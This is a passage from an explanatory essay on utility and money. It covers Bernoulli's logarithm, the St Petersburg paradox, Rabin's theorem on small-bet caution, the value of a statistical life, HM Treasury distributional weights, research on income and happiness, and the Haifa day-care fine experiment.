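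He escapes Arrow's result in a similar way. His rule sets a level of well-being for each person and ranks an outcome higher when more people are above their own levels. It breaks ties by what is better for one particular person, then for another, and so on. The rule needs only each person's ranking and a count of people, and no single person always decides. It is an unattractive way to run a society, but it shows that the missing information was only part of the problem.

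One could fairly ask where λ or these special levels come from. One could also object that we could never tell whether everyone was really twice as well off as we had thought, and so couldn't know which outcome in the table was better. Nebel replies that some moral facts may be unknowable, and that we may also learn about well-being from our judgements about which outcomes are better. He grants that a theory without special amounts is simpler and, other things being equal, preferable. Whether other things are equal depends on how strongly one believes in prioritarianism, so the requirement can't settle that question in advance.

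Freedom to choose special amounts can also produce nonsense. Suppose we know only how each person ranks the options, and someone picks a utility function for each person and adds up the results. Nebel compares this to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches. The formula always gives an answer, but the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Anyone who adds up ordinal utilities makes this mistake, and the numbers make it easy to overlook.

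The hardest case is the total well-being of a population. Many philosophers discuss whether a vast number of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Derek Parfit wrote that the many lives might contain a greater total, just as there might be more milk in a vast heap of bottles that each held one drop. Nebel (2023) observes in *The Sum of Well-Being* that even philosophers who deny that the total is all that matters assume it exists. But we can't combine lives the way we can pour milk into one container. One of Nebel's suggestions is to imagine a single person living one life after another, and to ask which single life would be exactly as good for them as the whole sequence. If we can make sense of that question, we can make sense of a total without using numbers, but if we can't, assigning a number to each life and adding them up won't give us a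 total.

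## Utility and money

Money and utility are different quantities. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, separated them in 1738 because judging gambles by money alone led to bad choices. Money is still a tempting measure of utility because sums of money add up and everyone agrees what twice as much money means, whereas it is unclear whether the well-being of different lives adds up. People who hear that anyone with consistent preferences has a utility function sometimes wrongly conclude that such a person must have a price for everything.

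### Bernoulli's logarithm

*Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of Bernoulli's Latin paper, begins with a rule for valuing gambles that mathematicians of his day agreed on. One multiplies each possible gain by the number of ways it can occur, adds the products and divides by the total number of cases. Under this rule, a gamble is worth its average winnings.

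Bernoulli imagined a poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, but the man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would be wise to buy it. Bernoulli explained this by proposing that a small gain adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. Utility is then a logarithmic function of wealth, so a given percentage gain adds the same utility to any fortune.

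Suppose the poor man owns 100 ducats besides the ticket. With logarithmic utility, he would find the ticket exactly as good as a sure sum of about 1,318 ducats, its certainty equivalent, so an offer of 9,000 is far more than the ticket is worth to him. Anyone who owns more than 49,500 ducats also gains expected utility by buying the ticket for 9,000.

We can do the same calculation for someone with $10,000 who may bet $5,000 on a fair coin. They will end up with $15,000 or $5,000. The average is $10,000, so by the old rule the bet is exactly as good as not betting. With logarithmic utility, its expected utility is

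½ log 15,000 + ½ log 5,000 = log √(15,000 × 5,000) ≈ log 8,660.

Taking the bet is therefore as good as having $8,660 for certain, and as bad as losing $1,340 for certain. The person should risk the $5,000 only if they stand to win more than $10,000, because √(20,000 × 5,000) is 10,000.

### The St Petersburg game

Bernoulli also used the logarithm on a puzzle that his cousin Nicolas had posed in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If heads first comes up on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars. (The game gets its name from the academy in St Petersburg that published Bernoulli's paper.)

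| First heads on toss | Chance | Prize | Chance × prize | Utility (base-2 logarithm) | Chance × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | 3 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Sum over all tosses | 1 | | Infinite | | 2 |

Every possible length of game adds a dollar to the average winnings, so by the old rule a player should give everything they own for a single game. Hardly anyone would pay much, since three quarters of games pay $4 or less.

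If the player starts with nothing and we take logarithms to base 2, the utility of the prize is the number of tosses. There is always a first toss, a second in half of all games, a third in a quarter, and so on, so the average number is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2. A sum of $4 has a utility of 2, so $4 is the game's certainty equivalent. Players who already have money should pay more, because winning only a small prize harms them less. Someone with $1,000 should pay up to about $11, and a millionaire up to about $21.

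Another reply is that no casino could offer this game. If the bank can pay at most 2^30 dollars, a little over a billion, the average winnings are only $31. This is a sensible answer for anyone who actually receives the offer, but a theory of preference should also let us judge how good the unlimited game would be.

Bernoulli's logarithmic utility doesn't keep expected utility finite if prizes grow fast enough, as the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. Suppose the prize for a first heads on toss n is 2^(2^n) dollars, so that the first four prizes are $4, $16, $256 and $65,536. The base-2 logarithm of the nth prize is 2^n and its probability is 1/2^n, so each possible length of game adds 1 to expected utility, which is therefore infinite. A person with logarithmic utility would give up all but their last dollar for a one-in-a-billion chance of playing. They would also be indifferent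 between this game and a version in which every prize is twice as large.

The same trick works against any utility function for money that has no upper limit, since for each n we can find a sum with a utility of at least 2^n. It also breaks the Archimedean axiom, if we extend that axiom to gambles with infinitely many prizes. The axiom then requires that a small enough chance of playing, with $1 otherwise, be worse than $2 for certain, but here no chance is small enough. The remedy is a bounded utility function, which never exceeds some limit. For example, a gain of m dollars could have a utility of m/(m + 1 million), which is 0.5 at $1 million, 0.99 at $99 million, and always less than 1.

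A bounded utility function also has odd consequences. With this function, someone offered $99 million would refuse to exchange it for a gamble with equal chances of $49 million and a larger prize, however large. The $49 million has a utility of 0.98 and the prize's utility is always below 1, so the gamble's expected utility is always below 0.99, the utility of $99 million. Refusing may be reasonable for someone who would spend the money on themselves and soon run out of things to buy, but it is much less reasonable for someone who would spend it on vaccines, since the hundred-millionth dollar can still protect a child.

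### Enjoying money less, or disliking risk

Someone with $10,000 who refuses an even bet of $5,000 may resemble either of the two coffee drinkers. Gaining $5,000 might add less satisfaction than losing $5,000 would take away, or the person might simply dislike putting their savings at risk. Economists call the refusal risk aversion in either case.

The two explanations can also combine. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the square root of their wealth, but their choices between gambles fit the logarithm. If they cared only about average satisfaction, the bet would be worth

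((√15,000 + √5,000)/2)² ≈ $9,330.

Of the $1,340 that the bet costs them, $670 then comes from diminishing satisfaction and $670 from caution about satisfaction itself. But we can infer only the total from the person's choices between gambles. To divide it, we need separate evidence about satisfaction, and Greaves doubts that "twice as much well-being" has a clear enough meaning to provide it.

The distinction matters when a decision involves no risk. A government considering a tax on the rich to help the poor wants to know how much good a dollar does at different incomes. If people refuse gambles mainly because they dislike risk, their refusals will make the value of a dollar seem to fall faster with income than it does.

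### Why expected utility can't explain caution over small bets

Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Someone with logarithmic utility should refuse this bet only if they own less than $1,100. If they own $50,000, the bet is worth about $4.89 to them, almost the full average gain of $5. Yet *Anomalies in expected utility theory* reports that 71% of a group of private banking clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, turned down a modest bet.

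In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that no utility function, however sharply curved, can plausibly explain these refusals. If an expected utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 whatever their wealth, they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning *any* sum.

A rough version of the proof needs only arithmetic. Since the person refuses the bet, the $110 they might win adds no more utility than the $100 they might lose takes away. So a dollar won is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as a dollar lost. If every extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, an extra dollar must lose at least an eleventh of its value each time the person becomes $210 richer, the difference between losing the bet and winning it.

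This sounds mild, but it compounds. By the time the person is $2,100 richer, a dollar is worth less than 39% of what it is worth now, and at $21,000 it is worth less than a ten-thousandth. Measured in dollars at their present value, all the money they could ever win is worth at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310.

In the other direction, each dollar becomes at least a tenth more valuable to them for every $210 they lose. A loss of $1,680 is eight such steps, and it lowers their utility by more than 2,400 times what a dollar is worth to them now. They must therefore refuse a 50-50 bet between losing $1,680 and winning $1 billion. Rabin's more careful calculation lowers the loss to $1,000.

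A similar result holds even if the person would refuse the small bet only at some levels of wealth. Someone who has $290,000 and would refuse the bet at any wealth below $300,000 would also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

Nobody is that cautious, so the declining value of money can't be the usual reason for refusing small bets. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested that people care about gains and losses rather than total wealth, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If it hurts twice as much, losing $100 outweighs winning $110, but a prize of just over $2,000 justifies risking $1,000. Buchak's rule for weighting risk also avoids the absurdity. With r(p) = p² and every dollar valued equally, a person refuses the small bet but will risk $1,000 for anything above $3,000.

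Some economists defend expected utility theory by pointing out that its axioms don't specify what the outcomes are. If we describe the outcomes as "losing $100" and "winning $110" rather than as levels of total wealth, Rabin's proof no longer applies. Others answer that this gives up the theory's main idea about money, since two people who end up equally rich could then have different utilities because one started richer. As with the polite guest and the last apple, whether the objection succeeds depends on which differences between outcomes we count.

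I find it hard to defend the small-scale caution itself, at least for people with savings. Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred of them would win $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. People face many small bets, such as going without phone insurance, and someone who declines each favourable one because it might lose gives up a nearly certain overall gain.

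### A life without a price, and a risk with one

Someone can have a utility function without having a price for everything, because the utility of money can be bounded. Suppose a person's present situation has a utility of 0, and a gain of m dollars has a utility of m/(m + 1 million), which is always less than 1. If death has a utility of −10 however much money comes with it, no payment can compensate this person for certain death.

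They will still accept some risks for money. A chance p of death is worth taking for a payment of m dollars if

(1 − p) × u(m) − 10p > 0.

Since u(m) is always below 1, this is possible only if 1 − p is greater than 10p, so p must be less than 1 in 11.

| Chance of death | Payment at which the risk becomes acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,111 |
| 1 in 100 | $112,360 |
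| 1 in 20 | $1.1 million |
| 1 in 12 | $10 million |
| 1 in 11 or more | No sum is enough |

This person satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They don't give their life lexical priority over money, because they will accept a small risk of death for $10, but no sum would persuade them to accept certain death. We could replace death with the betrayal of a friend and get the same table. Some utility functions imply a price for everything, but this depends on their shape and doesn't follow from the existence of a utility function.

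The word "price" is also ambiguous. It can mean the most that someone would pay to escape certain death, which is always finite because it cannot exceed what they own or can borrow. It can also mean the least that they would accept in exchange for dying, and there may be no amount that is enough.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments need a price for small risks because they must decide how much to spend on crash barriers and clean air. Suppose each of 100,000 people faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. The person in the table wants $10 to accept a one-in-a-million risk, which gives the same figure.

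Nobody in this example has agreed to die for $10 million, and we don't know whose death the money would prevent. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100,000 would have died anyway. The rate also applies only to small risks. At a risk of 1 in 12, the person in the table demands $10 million, or $120 million per expected death, and no amount of money would persuade them to accept a higher risk.

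*HM Treasury's The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guide to judging public spending, makes the same distinction. Its "value of a prevented fatality" is the value of a small change in the chance of losing a statistical life, not the value of a life. The guide argues that leaving this value out would in effect treat safety as worth nothing. It adds that these values are not meant for emergencies or rescues. When miners are trapped underground, we know who will die without help, and each of them faces a risk far too large for a rate based on small risks.

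### When rich and poor bid for the same thing

What people would pay depends on what they have, as well as on how much they want something. Suppose a city can build a park in one of two neighbourhoods. We'll assume that everyone's utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth, plus whatever they get from the park, and that we can compare these utilities between people. (As the two travellers showed, choices between gambles can't establish that.)

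| Resident | Wealth | Utility from the park | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | $1,000 |
| Poor neighbourhood | $10,000 | 0.05 | $488 |

The poor resident would gain fifty times as much utility from the park, but the rich resident would pay about twice as much for it. If the neighbourhoods are the same size and the city decides by willingness to pay, it will build the park in the rich neighbourhood, where residents hardly care about it.

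The same problem affects safety. If two people have logarithmic utility and one is a hundred times richer, the richer one will pay about a hundred times as much to avoid the same small loss of utility. A government that used the amount each person would pay would therefore protect the rich first. The British values avoid this because they are averages from representative samples of the population and apply to everyone.

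But using one average value of a statistical life for everyone can hurt poor people when they have to pay for the safety themselves. Suppose a building rule raises every tenant's rent by $100 and removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. At $10 million per statistical life, the rule breaks even. A tenant who can spare only $30 for this would rather keep the $100 and accept the risk. If the government pays for the work by taxing richer people, the same tenant gains.

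### Official weights

*The Green Book* corrects for differences in income by giving more weight to money that goes to poorer households. After adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of each household, analysts calculate

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

The 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra money declines. If income rises by 1%, the value of another pound falls by about 1.3%. Economists call this number the elasticity of marginal utility. Bernoulli's logarithm has an elasticity of 1.

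| Group's income | Weight if the elasticity is 1.0 | Weight at 1.3 | Weight at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 2 | 2.46 | 2.83 |
| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

A policy might cost each household on twice the median income £1,000 and give £500 to each household on half the median, with equal numbers of both. It loses £500 for each pair of households if no weights are applied, but gains about £825 with the official weights. HM Treasury requires analysts to show both results, which seems right, because a minister can then see how much of the case for the policy depends on the weights.

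The choice of 1.3 is not fully settled. *HM Treasury's Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, which compares benefits now with benefits to later and probably richer people, assumes an elasticity of 1.0, though it also lists published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. An extra pound therefore counts for 41p if it goes to a household twice as rich as the median today, but for 50p, before any other discounting, if it goes to future people twice as rich as we are. It is hard to see why being richer should reduce the value of a pound more between neighbours than between generations. The choice also matters for Menger's problem, because the utility of money has an upper limit at any elasticity above 1 but not at 1, where utility is logarithmic.

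American policy has moved away from weights. In Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. The November 2023 revision let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*). It applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The Office rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Agencies that follow the 2003 version can still describe who gains and who loses, but their totals will give every dollar equal weight.

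Opponents of weighting argue that governments should choose the projects with the largest total benefits and help poor people through taxes and welfare payments, which can reach them more cheaply than a badly placed park. This is a good argument when the government makes the payments, but otherwise the poor neighbourhood gets neither the park nor the money.

### Does more money make people happier?

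Weights are based on the claim that an extra dollar does less good for people who already have more. Happiness surveys offer some evidence on this without involving gambles.

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed over 450,000 responses to an American telephone survey in which people reported whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment or sadness during much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with the logarithm of household income, then levelled off. They put the threshold at about $75,000 a year. That figure became famous, but it was only the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

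Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at that moment, usually three times a day, and collected more than 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

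The two sides then worked together on Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) looked separately at more and less happy people within each income band. The slopes below show how quickly happiness rises with the logarithm of income at four points in the lower part of the happiness distribution.

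| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness levelled off at an income of about $100,000. Among happier people it kept rising, and for the happiest group it rose faster above that income. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because most people on high incomes gave the most cheerful answer to every question, so the survey measured degrees of misery but not of happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement or clinical depression, may be ones that money can't relieve.

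The evidence for the threshold is weaker than it looks, although the explanation is a natural one. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the $100,000 figure came from the earlier study and wasn't estimated from the new data. The method also let happiness jump suddenly at that income. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a line with a bend fitted at best slightly better than a straight one, and any levelling off among the unhappy came only after $200,000, where there were few people. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, which shares its main title with the paper Arslan criticises, argues that well-being does reach a plateau at around $200,000.

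Evidence on life satisfaction, people's judgement of their lives as a whole, is just as divided. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys of more than a million people, using algorithms that don't assume a particular relationship between income and satisfaction. Satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income over much of the range, but stopped rising at a household income of about £40,000 in Britain and €50,000 in Germany, adjusted for household size. They found no such limit in the United States, but the survey there put everyone with $100,000 or more in one band, so it couldn't have detected a limit above that. They also compared people with the same health, working hours and home ownership, which leaves out any satisfaction that money brings by buying a house or better health.

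*Money and Happiness (2024)* compares 33,269 Americans with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy, according to *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, Knowledge at Wharton's account of this study by Killingsworth. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes. This is consistent with diminishing returns, because a logarithm predicts something similar. Going from $15,000 to $75,000 takes just over two doublings, and from $75,000 to $5 million about six.

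All these effects are small for the amounts most people can hope to gain. In Killingsworth and colleagues' data, the typical person with $250,000 a year was about five points happier on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000. That is roughly 1.2 points for each doubling of income, so an extra $10,000 would correspond to about 0.7 of a point more happiness for someone on $20,000 and less than 0.1 for someone on $200,000. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

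These comparisons are between different people, who may be happy for reasons that also make them rich. Lotteries come closer to an experiment. In a 2020 study of Swedish winners, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade and had smaller effects on happiness. So money probably causes some of the difference.

The surveys support Bernoulli's claim that an extra dollar matters less to people who have more. That justifies some weighting, but not a precise elasticity, because we don't know whether a rise from 60 to 65 on a happiness scale is as large as a rise from 80 to 85. If it isn't, the true curve is steeper or flatter than the logarithm.

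### The day-care fines

So far, this report has treated money as one more good that people can have more or less of. Attaching a sum to an act can also change how people see the act, as the research on taboo trade-offs found. "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, studies a more ordinary case.

Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, late collections at the six centres about doubled. The centres abolished the fine in week 17, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

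If we treat lateness as a single option with a fixed utility, this makes no sense, because the fine could only have made lateness less attractive. But if the fine also reduced the parents' guilt, that could explain the result. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Period | Extra time | Guilt | Fine | Total for being late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 8 | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| During the fine | 8 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
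| After the fine | 8 | −2 | 0 | 6 |

Before the fine, a parent who arrived late was taking advantage of a teacher's kindness. Once there was a fine, the parent was buying a cheap service. Removing the fine made the service free but didn't bring back the guilt.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contracts had not mentioned any penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something worse than a fine, such as the centre refusing to keep the child. When the centre introduced only a small fine, parents may have concluded that being late was less risky than they had thought, much as the offer of cocaine changed what Sen's guest expected from tea.

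We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and ten centres in one city are a small sample. The experiment also doesn't show that fines are ineffective. With the numbers in the table, any fine that lowered parents' utility by more than 6 units would have made them punctual, however it affected their guilt. But a manager who simply subtracted 3 from the original −2 would have predicted fewer late parents, when the number roughly doubled at six centres.
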